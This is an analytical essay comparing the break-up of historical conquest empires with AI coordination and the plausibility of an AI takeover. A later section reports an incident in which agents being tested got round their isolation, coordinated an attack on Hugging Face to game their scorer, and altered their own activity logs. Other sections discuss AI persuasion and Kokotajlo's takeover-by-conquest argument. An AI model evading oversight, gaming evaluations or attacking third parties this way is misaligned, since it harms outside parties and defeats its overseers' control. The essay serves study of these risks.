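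In 656, soldiers from Egypt and Iraq killed the caliph Uthman, angry about how he shared out offices and money. Ali became caliph, but Mu'awiya, who had governed Syria for more than fifteen years and had a loyal army, refused to recognise him. The two sides fought an indecisive battle at Siffin, on the Euphrates, in 657. A former supporter murdered Ali in 661, and Mu'awiya took over the whole state. He named his son Yazid as his heir, but a second civil war began when Mu'awiya died in 680. It ended only in 692, when Abd al-Malik's Syrian troops captured Mecca and killed the rival caliph there.

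The uncertain succession was the main cause of these wars, and the regional armies decided who won. The state reunited both times, partly because the main claimants wanted to lead all Muslims. Unlike Ptolemy, who could be content with Egypt, a man who claimed to be Muhammad's successor could hardly settle for one province. Conquest also resumed, and Taagepera's figures show almost no growth between 655 and 661, then an increase from 6.7 to 9.0 million square kilometres by 700.

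In 750 the Abbasids, descendants of Muhammad's uncle, overthrew the Umayyad dynasty, and a surviving Umayyad prince made himself ruler of Spain in 756. His successors did not claim the title of caliph until 929. In 800 the caliph Harun al-Rashid let a commander in North Africa keep his province and pass it on to his family in return for 40,000 dinars a year. Giving up control improved Harun's budget, because the government there had until then needed a subsidy of 100,000 dinars a year from Egypt.

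Provinces kept leaving even when nobody disputed who was caliph, so governors with their own revenue mattered most in this final break-up. In Taagepera's table, the caliphs controlled 4.6 million square kilometres in 847 and still had formal recognition in another 4.9 million. By 900 they controlled only 1 million, and in 945 they lost political power altogether.

### Distance and the end of plunder

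A ruler can't easily punish a distant governor. Ausubel examined twenty empires and found that their borders lay about two weeks from the capital by the fastest transport of the time. The Mongols fit this fairly well. Baghdad is a little over 5,000 km in a straight line from the Mongol capital, Karakorum, so a messenger travelling at the top speeds Marco Polo reported would have needed 13 to 16 days. But an army moving at 26 km a day would have taken more than six months, so the Great Khan could learn of a revolt in Iran months before his army could get there.

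Distance made all three empires harder to hold together, but it doesn't explain when they split. Before Alexander, the Persian kings had ruled nearly the same lands, with the same roads, for about two centuries. The Mongol war of 1260 began between neighbours in China and Mongolia, and the first Muslim civil war was mostly between Syria and Iraq.

Plunder gave governors a reason to stay loyal. In a made-up example, a governor collects 100 in taxes and sends 40 to the capital. While the conquests continue, he gets back 50 as his share of the plunder, so he gains 10 by being loyal. When they stop, he gets back only 10, and loyalty costs him 30. He will then rebel if he expects to lose less than 30 from being punished, allowing for the chance that no army comes.

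The caliphate is the best evidence that conquest empires split when they run out of plunder. It had stopped growing by about 720, and the Umayyads fell thirty years later. Khalid Blankinship argues in *The End of the Jihad State* (1994) that their government depended on continual expansion and that a series of defeats wore out its Syrian army. A lack of plunder explains much less in the other two cases. When the Mongol empire split in 1260, the Mongols had not yet conquered the Song, their richest target. Alexander's generals still had the Persian treasuries and used them to pay for their wars against each other.

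### Dynasties that outlived the empires

Conquerors usually kept ruling after their empire split. Taagepera dates the Mongol break-up to 1310 rather than 1260, because the other khanates had formally recognised the Great Khan again for a few years. He gives the four successor states a combined area of about 24 million square kilometres, the same as the whole empire just before, so the Mongols lost no territory in the split. Kublai's dynasty, the Yuan, kept China until 1368.

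Chinggis Khan's name remained politically useful even longer. In the late fourteenth century the conqueror Timur, who could not claim descent from him in the male line, ruled Central Asia nominally on behalf of men who could. According to a ranking of dynasties in Random Lives' *What was the biggest state?* (2026), Chinggis Khan's descendants ruled at least one state until 1847. The Seleucid and Ptolemaic dynasties, founded by two of Alexander's generals, lasted into the first century BC.

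Abd al-Malik's Syrian troops had replaced the original conquerors well before the caliphate broke up. The Abbasids came to power with troops from Khurasan, in northeastern Iran, and in the ninth century they relied increasingly on Turkish slave soldiers. By then few of the soldiers belonged to Muhammad's tribe, although the caliphs still did.

### How long empires last

Several researchers besides Taagepera have tried to measure the lifespans of empires. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) uses Taagepera's earlier data, and *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeats the test on a larger list. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) covers 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

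| Study | Sample | Main finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | 78 large states | Median of 130 years above half of maximum size | Break-up dates are matters of judgement |
| Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BC to AD 600 | Mean of about 220 years; the risk of collapse doesn't change with age | Ends before the caliphate and the Mongols |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires | Mean of 298 years, median of 210; same conclusion about risk | Dates come from many sources and definitions |
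| *The vulnerability of aging states* | 324 premodern states | Risk rises for the first 200 years, then levels off | Does not identify what causes the rise |

If the risk of collapse never changes, an empire with an expected life of 220 years has a 63 percent chance of surviving the next century, whether it is ten years old or three hundred. About 22 percent of such empires would end within 54 years, the time the Mongols stayed united after 1206, so the Mongol split would not be unusual. Only about 6 percent would end within 13 years, roughly the time from Alexander's invasion to the first war between his generals.

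Taagepera also found that states that grew slowly tended to last a little longer. His average trend is D = 25√R, where R is a state's rise time in years (from 20 to 80 percent of its maximum size) and D is the number of years it stayed above half that maximum. With rise times of about 65 years for the caliphate and 40 for the Mongols, the formula predicts durations of roughly 200 and 160 years. Interpolating between the dates in his table gives durations of about 185 and 85 years. Dating the Mongol break-up to 1260 instead of 1310 reduces the Mongol figure to about 35.

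The correlation between rise time and lifespan is weak, and Taagepera doubts most of the rise times of twenty years or less. Some of these states had taken over an older one. For the same reason, he treats Persia under Darius and under Alexander as one state with a new ruler, so his method can't show whether fast conquest shortened the life of Alexander's empire.

Of these datasets, Taagepera's is the easiest to check, because he lists each area with its date and source. Ciliberti's is larger but cruder. It measures size by counting the modern countries inside an empire, and it treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* points out the same inconsistency in a map by Turchin. Ciliberti found no significant departure from constant risk, but he took the average of his theoretical curve from the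 same data, which makes a departure harder to detect.

Scheffer's finding contradicts the idea of constant risk and would make young states the safest. That may partly reflect which states the datasets include. *Size and duration of empires growth-decline curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.*, one of the articles behind Arbesman's data, covers about thirty of the "best known" empires and states. A conquest that fell apart within a few years is less likely to be well known, unless someone like Alexander led it. None of these studies measures what happens when a founder dies.

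The computer simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* suggests that very large states don't last longer than others. Few rivals can conquer them, but they collapse from within when their elites outnumber the positions available. This usually takes about 200 years or more in the model, which is much too slow to explain why Alexander's empire or the Mongol empire split.

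### Is there a limit of 60 million people?

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, has an informal theory that population size caused the splits instead. Writing below the transcript of Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the commenter claims that large premodern empires rarely had many more than 60 million people, and that those that grew beyond this soon split. The main example is the Mongol Empire, with about 110 million.

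The Seeking Questions blog post *Computational Limits of Empire* (2017) makes the same argument in more detail. It starts from the United States census of 1880, which took eight years to tabulate. The government used punch-card machines for the 1890 census, which counted 63 million people. The post suggests that earlier governments may have been unable to process enough information to rule a larger population. It gives peak populations of about 60 million for Rome and 50 million for Persia, but describes the comparison as far from systematic.

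Random Lives provides a rough check by combining a dataset of historical borders with a map of estimated past populations. By its estimates, the Ming dynasty, which ruled China for more than 250 years, peaked at 87 million people. The Yuan reached 85 million, so one piece of the divided Mongol Empire alone was well over the supposed limit.

These estimates are also unreliable. The same list gives Persia 17 million people, a third of the figure in the blog post, and starts the Southern Song dynasty about a century too early. *Collections* describes McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), a standard source for such numbers, as "mostly built on sand". Taagepera relied heavily on the *Atlas* for his population figures.

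Even if there is a limit on how many people an empire can hold, it would explain at most one of the three break-ups. Alexander's empire had perhaps 20 to 35 million people and split fastest. Taagepera puts the caliphate at about 34 million in 800, when it had already lost Spain and was losing North Africa.

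## Whether better organization is a form of technology

The strongest challenge to the idea that the Mongols won without technological superiority comes from the anthropologist Samuel Rumschlag, who argued in 2018 that they did better than the Huns partly because they had better equipment. The Huns came from the same steppe tradition and also fought mainly as mounted archers, but they conquered much less. Their empire also broke up even faster than Alexander's. Attila died in 453, and within about two years his subject peoples had rebelled and beaten his sons.

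### Hun bows and Mongol bows

The Huns and the Mongols both used composite bows, with a wooden core, horn on the side facing the archer and sinew on the other. Drawing the bow squeezes the horn and stretches the sinew, and both spring back when the archer lets go. Hun bowmakers added stiff bone plates to the grip and tips, which kept damp and temperature changes from warping the wood. But bone weighs about twice as much as hardwood, and the plates stored no energy, so part of the force of every shot went into moving them. The Mongols left the plates off, so their arrows should have flown faster and hit harder.

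Rumschlag's other evidence is that excavators at Hun sites have found bits, bridle ornaments and pieces of wooden saddles, but no stirrups. A rider with stirrups can rise slightly to steady his aim, use his legs and trunk to draw a heavier bow, and steer with his knees while he shoots. But stirrups weren't essential. Michael Loades tried shooting from a replica of an ancient saddle with four horns, and found that leaning into the front horns lifted him almost as well as standing in stirrups.

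There is very little evidence about the bows. Only two complete Mongol bows survive from around the period. The one found in 2010 dates from the fourteenth or fifteenth century, after the conquests. Most specialists date the other to the twelfth or thirteenth century, but some put it as late as 1720, and one argument for the early date is that it looks like the bow found in 2010. No complete Hun bow survives. Rumschlag acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate how much energy the bone plates wasted.

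A bigger problem is that the Mongols' rivals on the steppe had the same equipment. Riders there had used stirrups for some eight hundred years by 1206. Rumschlag accepts that many peoples closer in time to the Mongols had similar gear and achieved far less. His argument can help explain why steppe cavalry was more dangerous in 1200 than in 450, but not why Temüjin beat the Naiman.

The Mongols' enemies further away had also improved since Attila's time. Bret Devereaux suggests on his blog ACOUP that by the Middle Ages most Eurasian peoples with strong archery traditions used war bows of roughly similar power. He thinks bows may have become heavier because more soldiers wore good armour, though he calls the evidence for ancient bows thin. If he is right, a Mongol archer had a better bow than a Hun but faced better-protected enemies.

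### From bows to any means to a purpose

So far "technology" has meant equipment, but many scholars use the word more broadly. The economist W. Brian Arthur defines a technology as basically "a means to fulfill a human purpose", according to a review of his book by Aronson (2010). In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, Arthur imagines a catalogue of every technology that has ever existed, and includes "organizational forms" alongside devices and algorithms. Schrepel (2024), in *The evolution of economies, technologies, and other institutions*, explains that Arthur also treats firms and institutions as technologies in a broad sense. By this definition, Chinggis Khan's rule for dividing plunder and his soldiers' bows were both technologies.

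Technology Liberation Front's *Defining “Technology”* (2014) quotes two different definitions of technology by the same historian, Thomas Hughes. In one book he called it a creative process involving human ingenuity, and in another an effort to organize the world so that people can invent and produce goods and services.

The economist Richard Nelson's *Physical and Social Technologies, and Their Evolution* divides technology into two kinds. A physical technology is something like a seed or a vaccine, while a social technology is a way of dividing, organizing and governing work. The Mongol decimal units, the caliphs' stipend register and Philip's system of junior officers would all be social technologies.

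A broad definition of technology suits Arthur's purpose, which is to explain how people build new technologies by combining old ones, but it is riskier for explaining wars. Suppose someone claims that the side with better technology always wins. If an army with worse bows won through better discipline, that person could count the discipline as the better technology. No battle could then count against the claim, so it can't explain why anyone won.

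Arthur's definition can be used without making this mistake. Japan did not use the typhoon that wrecked Kublai's fleet in 1281 as a means to a purpose, so even under this broad definition its victory was partly luck. The claim that the winner had better technology becomes empty only when someone infers the technology from the victory itself, which is also the problem with Ibn Khaldun's group solidarity. To avoid this, we have to describe an advantage in terms an observer could have checked before the battle, such as whether soldiers stop to plunder or whether separate columns reach a meeting point on the same day.

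### Capturing, buying and copying

Equipment and organization also differ in how easily an enemy can adopt them. That depends on whether the enemy could capture, buy or copy the advantage, how long this would take, and whether it would still work for them.

Nelson gives several reasons why physical technologies usually spread more easily. Farmers could buy exactly the same hybrid corn seed as their neighbours and see the results in the next harvest. The seed first went on sale in the 1920s, and by the 1950s nearly all American corn farmers used it. Doctors could compare children who had received the polio vaccine with children who hadn't.

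Nelson contrasts this with quality circles, regular meetings in which small groups of workers look for ways to improve a product. American firms copied them from Japan in the 1980s, but each firm did something different under the same name, and most statistical studies found no significant effect. Nelson says much the same about the "M form", which splits a large company into divisions that each handle a few products or markets. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on it, and he knows of no serious research showing that it works better now than it did fifty years ago.

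A Khwarazmian officer who wanted to copy the Mongols in 1219 could have seen that they won, but not whether they won because of their units of ten, the hostages in the guard, their rules about plunder or Genghis Khan's leadership. Historians still disagree about the cause.

The difference is only a tendency, however. Some equipment is very hard to adopt. According to Theophanes, in 812 the Bulgars captured 36 of the bronze tubes used to spray Greek fire, along with a supply of the liquid, but there is no sign that they ever used them. Organization can also spread quickly when there is someone to teach it. Before the battle of Raphia in 217 BC, the Greek rulers of Egypt spent roughly two years training about 20,000 Egyptians to fight as a Macedonian phalanx. Those Egyptians helped win the battle, and Polybius blames the revolt that followed on the confidence it gave them.

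### Armies with similar equipment

If equipment decided these wars, armies with similar equipment should have done about equally well. The table lists four pairs of similarly equipped opponents, along with other differences that might explain each result.

| Winner | Opponent | Differences in equipment | Other differences besides organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongols under Temüjin | Kereyit and Naiman | None known | Temüjin's own ability |
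| Macedonians | Greek mercenaries in Persian service | Macedonians had longer pikes and smaller shields | Different cavalry and commanders |
| Muslim armies | The Ghassan, Arab allies of Byzantium | The Ghassan may have had better armour | Religion; Byzantium's lack of money |
| Mamluks of Egypt | Mongols in Syria, 1260 | Mamluks probably had larger horses and more armour | Most of the Mongol army had left |

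The steppe peoples offer the closest comparison. Men who had fought against Temüjin in 1203 and 1204 rode with him against the Jin a few years later, with the same kinds of bows and horses but under different commanders and rules. Temüjin's talent could explain some of the Mongols' success, but not all of it, since their armies kept winning for decades after he died.

The Greek mercenaries are a weaker comparison because the Macedonian infantry had the sarissa and they didn't. They do show that Darius could hire good infantry. Alexander hired Greeks too, and after Darius's murder he took many of Darius's last mercenaries into his own army at the same pay. But Darius couldn't hire a complete army whose infantry and cavalry had trained together for years.

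The Ghassan spoke Arabic and fought on horses and camels much like the Muslims' own. They lost at the Yarmuk as part of a Byzantine army, but in 684 Ghassan tribesmen fought in Syria for a different state, the Umayyad caliphate, and won. This makes it unlikely that the Muslims won because of their equipment. It doesn't show whether organization mattered more than religion, because the Muslims differed from the Ghassan at the Yarmuk in both government and faith.

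### The Mamluks at Ayn Jalut

The Mamluks were slave soldiers who had seized power in Egypt in 1250. Slave traders bought most of them as boys on the Qipchaq steppe, north of the Black Sea, and sold them in Cairo and Syria. They trained for years as archers and lancers, and their masters then freed them and gave them horses, weapons and pay. The Mongol conquest of the Qipchaqs had put many such boys on the market. Baybars, one of these boys, led the Mamluk vanguard in 1260 and soon became sultan.

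Hülegü's army took Aleppo and Damascus early that year. He then withdrew with most of his troops, probably because Möngke had died and Syria had too little summer pasture. He left perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 men under Kitbuqa, a general from the Naiman, a people Temüjin had conquered half a century before. Qutuz, the Mamluk sultan, killed Hülegü's envoys and marched north.

The armies met on 3 September 1260 at Ayn Jalut, in what is now northern Israel. The Mongols drove back one wing of the Mamluk army, but Qutuz rallied his men and counterattacked. A Syrian prince fighting for the Mongols left the field with his troops. Kitbuqa died, and the Mamluks took over most of Syria.

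The Mamluks bought people from the steppe who had its fighting skills, then gave them professional training that ordinary Mongol herdsmen lacked. Smith, the historian of Mongol logistics, argued that the Mamluks also had bigger horses and better weapons than the Mongols. If so, equipment partly explains their victory over Kitbuqa. Numbers may also be part of the explanation, since Kitbuqa had only part of the Mongol army. But the Mamluks beat a much larger Mongol army near Homs in 1281, before losing to another in 1299. Mongol organization did not guarantee victory against an enemy that could also shoot from horseback and stay in formation.

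### Why rich states can be slow to copy

Political scientists who study modern wars also try to separate an army's resources from how well it uses them. Stephen Biddle surveyed earlier explanations of victory and defeat in a 2004 book. Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises the three types he found: greater numbers, superior technology and "force employment", or how an army uses its troops and weapons.

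In *Military Power*, Biddle argues that the same new technology can have opposite effects depending on how armies fight. Since about 1900, firepower has been so deadly that soldiers who advance in the open have little chance. Armies that spread out, use cover and coordinate small units with artillery suffer much less, even when the enemy's weapons improve. Biddle describes this method in enough detail that we can check whether an army used it without knowing whether it won. His theory therefore avoids the circular reasoning that makes "better technology wins" empty.

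Biddle also cites the forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War, most of which overestimated American losses by more than a factor of ten. He thinks such estimates fail because they count troops and weapons but ignore skill. The forecasters may also have underestimated how good the American weapons were, so the error alone doesn't show that skill mattered more than weapons. Biddle's theory concerns modern firepower, so it doesn't show how much skill mattered in a fight with pikes or bows.

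Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. Rich states have an advantage with expensive innovations, but they often struggle with those that require new ways of recruiting, training or fighting, and this can favour smaller, more flexible rivals.

Al-Qaeda adopted suicide bombing, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both long established, didn't. According to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz explains this by how much the tactic required groups to change, even though it was cheap. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, cost a great deal but required relatively little reorganization. The book also found a gap between the spread of aircraft carriers and the spread of carrier warfare, since a navy that owns the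 ships still has to learn to fight with them.

Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to measure how rigid it was. Critics in an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange replied that size would be a better measure. Their objection mostly concerns terrorism, but it shows how hard it is to measure an organization's flexibility without looking at whether it changed. Also, all of Horowitz's cases come from roughly the last 150 years.

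Horowitz's theory fits Darius's failed attempt to catch up by giving his men longer spears. But in the ancient and medieval wars the loser often had no time to learn, which matters less in Horowitz's cases. Darius had a little over three years between the Granicus and Gaugamela. The Egyptians trained for less time before Raphia, but experienced Greek and Macedonian officers taught them. Shah Muhammad died little more than a year after the Mongols reached Otrar. The Song fought for decades, long enough to build the Mongols' trebuchets themselves. An advantage that decides a short war may not decide one that lasts long enough for the other side to copy it.

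### What depends on the label

The first Muslim armies won without better technology under the narrow definition, but with better social technology under Nelson's. People who prefer different definitions can still agree on every fact about the battles, and on what Byzantium would have had to do to win. Daniel Kokotajlo's comparison with AI takeover doesn't depend on the definition either, because it concerns whether a small group needs weapons that its enemies can't make.

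Calling better organization a technology affects what people expect to happen next, because we usually expect technology to accumulate. Equipment did accumulate on the steppe, where riders who had stirrups didn't go back to riding without them. Decimal military units were even older than stirrups, but the peoples of the steppe built large confederations and lost them again many times. Each new confederation could easily reuse the decimal ranks, but it had to rebuild the obedience that made them useful.

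For these wars it is therefore clearer to keep "technology" for equipment and to call the rest organization.

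## How well AI systems coordinate

Several writers expect AI systems to coordinate much better than people do, because a company that has trained one good system can start a thousand copies of it the same day. Temüjin, by contrast, needed decades to build an army that reliably obeyed him. Measurements so far are mixed, and most concern AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a computer or the internet.

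### Why copies might work well together

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people think too much about how smart a single AI system will be. He expects the larger advantages to be collective and to come from AI systems being digital. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes the passage, which is from his January 2025 essay on companies staffed entirely by AI.

The first of these advantages is that AI systems are easy to copy. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a human expert needs years of training and can't be duplicated, while a copy of an AI system needs only the computing power to run it. The Mongols would have had a similar advantage if they could have made as many copies of Subutai, one of their best generals, as they could feed.

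Copies also share the same training, so they should understand each other easily. An AI system can quickly pass on its entire working notes, whereas a person handing over a project has to summarise it and leaves things out. Thousands of copies can try different approaches to a problem at once and share what they find. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board), compares this to how humans overtook chimpanzees and took over the world. No single human was clever enough to do this alone, and it took millions of humans learning from each other.

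The most speculative advantage is merging goals. Some theorists describe an AI system's goals as a utility function, which scores every outcome by how much the system prefers it. Two systems with different functions could both adopt a weighted mixture of them, and would then have no reason to cheat each other. Wei Dai suggested this before 2019, when his *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* added a simpler route. Even without explicit utility functions, copies of one system that all serve the same person could run far larger parts of the economy than any company does now. Human companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees.

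Merging would work only if each system could check that the other had changed its goals, and today's language models have no explicit utility function to merge. Dai's simpler route requires only that copies of a system work well together, and researchers can test whether they do.

### A model of firms run by AI

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn some of these ideas into an economic model. They separate competence, meaning how good workers are at their tasks, from coordination, meaning how well they work together as a firm grows. In their worked example, a firm of m workers has

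output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^c ÷ (1+m)

where L is competence and c is coordination. The second term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The third is what each worker gains by building on colleagues' work. The division at the end reflects the fact that everyone's attention is spread over more colleagues.

If c is below 1, output per worker peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1−c) − 1 workers. The table applies the formula to several values of c, with L set to 1.

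| Coordination (c) | Best firm size | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.78 (human average in the example) | 7 | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.96 | 43 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1.04 | No limit | 7.6 with 1,000 workers, 10.0 with a million |

L has no effect on the best size. If an AI system beat every human at every task but coordinated only as well as an average person, firms run by it would still do best with about seven copies. Once c passes 1, each added copy makes the others more productive, and a single giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output. Smaller markets can still support smaller firms, including human ones.

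Moving c slightly past the threshold changes the size of firms much more than their productivity. When c is 1.04, for example, going from a thousand copies to a million raises output per copy by only about a third.

The model also gives human teams an advantage. A worker who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, because the weaker skill limits overall competence. A team with equal numbers of these coders and of writers with the reverse scores averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI system that scored 4 on both would beat any one of these people but not the team, and adding copies of it wouldn't help because they would all have the same weaknesses.

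Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and they describe the formula as a little "ad hoc". The model takes c as an input, so it can't be used to predict whether c will ever exceed 1 for AI systems. Imas and colleagues think current systems still coordinate fairly poorly.

### Groups of agents against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison. It tested nine language models on six kinds of task, first as single agents and then in four types of group. In one type, the agents worked separately and the system simply combined their results. The other three used a coordinator, debate among equals, or both. The table shows how the average success rate changed compared with a single agent.

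| Task | Best type of group | Worst type of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, single agents succeeded 35 percent of the time and groups with a coordinator 63 percent. The agents in a group could research different parts of a question at once, while a single agent went through its sources one by one. Minecraft tasks don't divide up like this. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check supplies that every agent could already see, and a third to move the stone and craft the wall.

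Kim and colleagues found that groups of agents tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This is only a rough rule, because their statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in results. On the office tasks, the best groups beat single agents even though single agents averaged 63 percent.

They also report that groups whose agents worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The groups' task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. Imas and colleagues quote the 17.2 figure without this qualification.

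The comparison also gave each group the same total computing budget as the single agent, so its members had to divide it. That is a fair way to compare designs, but it doesn't show whether a thousand copies, with enough computers to run them all, would get more done than one copy. They should on tasks that divide up well. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) similarly argues that the result depends on what the researchers hold constant.

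Some of the benefit of using a group of AI agents may come from their specialised instructions rather than from cooperation. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of such instructions can nearly match a group's performance while working faster and processing much less text. This stops working when the library grows too large, especially if the instructions are similar to each other.

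Groups of AI agents often fail because information gets lost in handoffs between agents, because the agents work at cross purposes, or because none of them properly checks the result. Imas and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which groups failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks for such reasons. A single agent would probably have failed at some of those tasks too, so the rates don't show how much working in a group hurt performance.

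They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Patel interviewed in September 2026. Brown attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, and most of the rest to single agents' ability to work for a long time. In training, groups of agents easily end up working independently instead of dividing the work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some found a way to leave messages in a software store that they all used. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts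 AI models and data.

Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer instead. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

Nobody had planned this organization. Within a day or so, one agent was directing work that eventually involved hundreds of others. Nine of the 30 agents that METR picked at random had received assignments that traced back to that agent. The agents set up mailboxes and rules for pausing or vetoing an action. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and the agents had a new one two days later.

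METR thinks the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, however long it ran. Some experiments were possible only because agents risked failing their own exercise so that others could learn from the result. They did this without the threat of execution, which was supposed to produce this kind of behaviour in a Mongol unit of ten.

However, the agents often gave up little by making these sacrifices. Many of the volunteers already expected to fail, and the agent that first proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt because the risk to its score was too high. METR also had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and only 21 wanted to help other agents. A commenter on a Planned Obsolescence blog post about the incident suggested that the agents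 were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating helped them do so. This explains most of the behaviour, though not the experiments that could help only others.

The incident is weaker evidence about AI systems that have less in common, because about 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single model and nearly all had the same goal. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they collaborated so readily.

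The cooperation was also clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. Worst of all, the group spent days on a problem that didn't exist. Within hours, agents had worked out answers that would have earned a passing score, but they wrongly expected OpenAI's scorer to check their records and reject any answer reached by cheating.

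METR never saw the agents find a general way around the scorer. A large share of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, so we don't know what they would have achieved with more time. The investigators had six days and left most of the reading to AI agents. They warn that this may have made the group being studied look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

### Persuading people

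Conquerors also needed people on the other side to join them, as Mazaeus joined Alexander and Lü Wenhuan joined Kublai. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was better at changing attitudes than both ordinary people and elite competitive debaters.

They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically each held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations more than the canvassers did, by a margin of 14.7 percent of the bonus.

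This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the money was real. But the conversations were written, while canvassers usually speak to people, often face to face. Giving away part of a small bonus is also very different from opening a city gate. Mazaeus changed sides after Alexander had beaten Darius and could offer him a province, and eloquence would not have replaced the victory or the offer. An advantage in conversation would help an AI system most where it needed many small favours, since its copies could talk to thousands of people at once.

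### Shared faults, readable messages and electricity

Identical training has a drawback, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three advisers each give the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 10 percent of the time. Three copies that all make the same mistakes will still be wrong 20 percent of the time, and their agreement will make the answer look more reliable than it is. The false belief about the scorer spread among agents that were nearly all copies of one model, though different systems might have made the same mistake after reading the same documents. An opponent who finds a trick that fools one copy can also use it on the others.

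Humans can read the agents' messages, at least for now, but this will protect people only if someone reads them in time and the records are accurate. METR obtained most of what the agents wrote to each other, along with the written reasoning of about 1,300 of them. The investigators read it weeks later and often found it hard to follow, while the agents often understood very short messages at once, perhaps because they were copies working on similar tasks. At least 96 agents had also altered parts of their own activity records, mostly in small, obvious tests.

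AI systems also need chips, electricity and data centres, all of which people build and maintain. Unlike a Mongol army, which could live off the land when it lost contact with home, an agent stops as soon as its computer does. This dependence mattered at the end of the Hugging Face attack, when the agents that stopped on 12 July included all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down, and activity on the message board soon fell sharply.

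AI systems' dependence on people may not last. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and they argue that economies and states have served people's needs partly because they could not run without people. Competition gives companies a reason to replace workers with AI wherever it is cheaper or better. If companies also do this in power plants and chip factories, they could remove AI systems' greatest weakness without the systems having to coordinate against anyone.

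## Whether the conquests make a fast AI takeover more plausible

An AI system that set out to take over the world would start with some computers belonging to a company, no money and no soldiers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thinks some people misunderstand how conquest works when they conclude that such a system could succeed only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined, perhaps by inventing weapons nobody else could match.

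In his talk on the conquistadors, Kokotajlo described conquest as a largely diplomatic process. A conqueror needs people to obey him, and they do when he has beaten his rivals or they expect everyone else to accept him. He can start with a weak opponent, add that opponent's soldiers to his army and use them against a stronger opponent. Some rivals join without a fight. Alexander, the caliphs and the Mongols all grew partly in this way, and became stronger than most of their neighbours only after they had begun conquering.

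Nobody has conquered the whole world, though. At its peak the Mongol Empire covered about a sixth of the land outside Antarctica. If each conquest makes the next one easier, it is odd that every empire stopped growing. One answer in the discussion below the talk was that messages take longer to arrive as an empire grows, and that people stick together less once their enemies are weak and far away. Slow messages would hardly be a problem for AI systems, but their alliances might also loosen once their enemies were weak.

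### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) takes its examples from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the emperor to a meeting and took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had seized ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean, although some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

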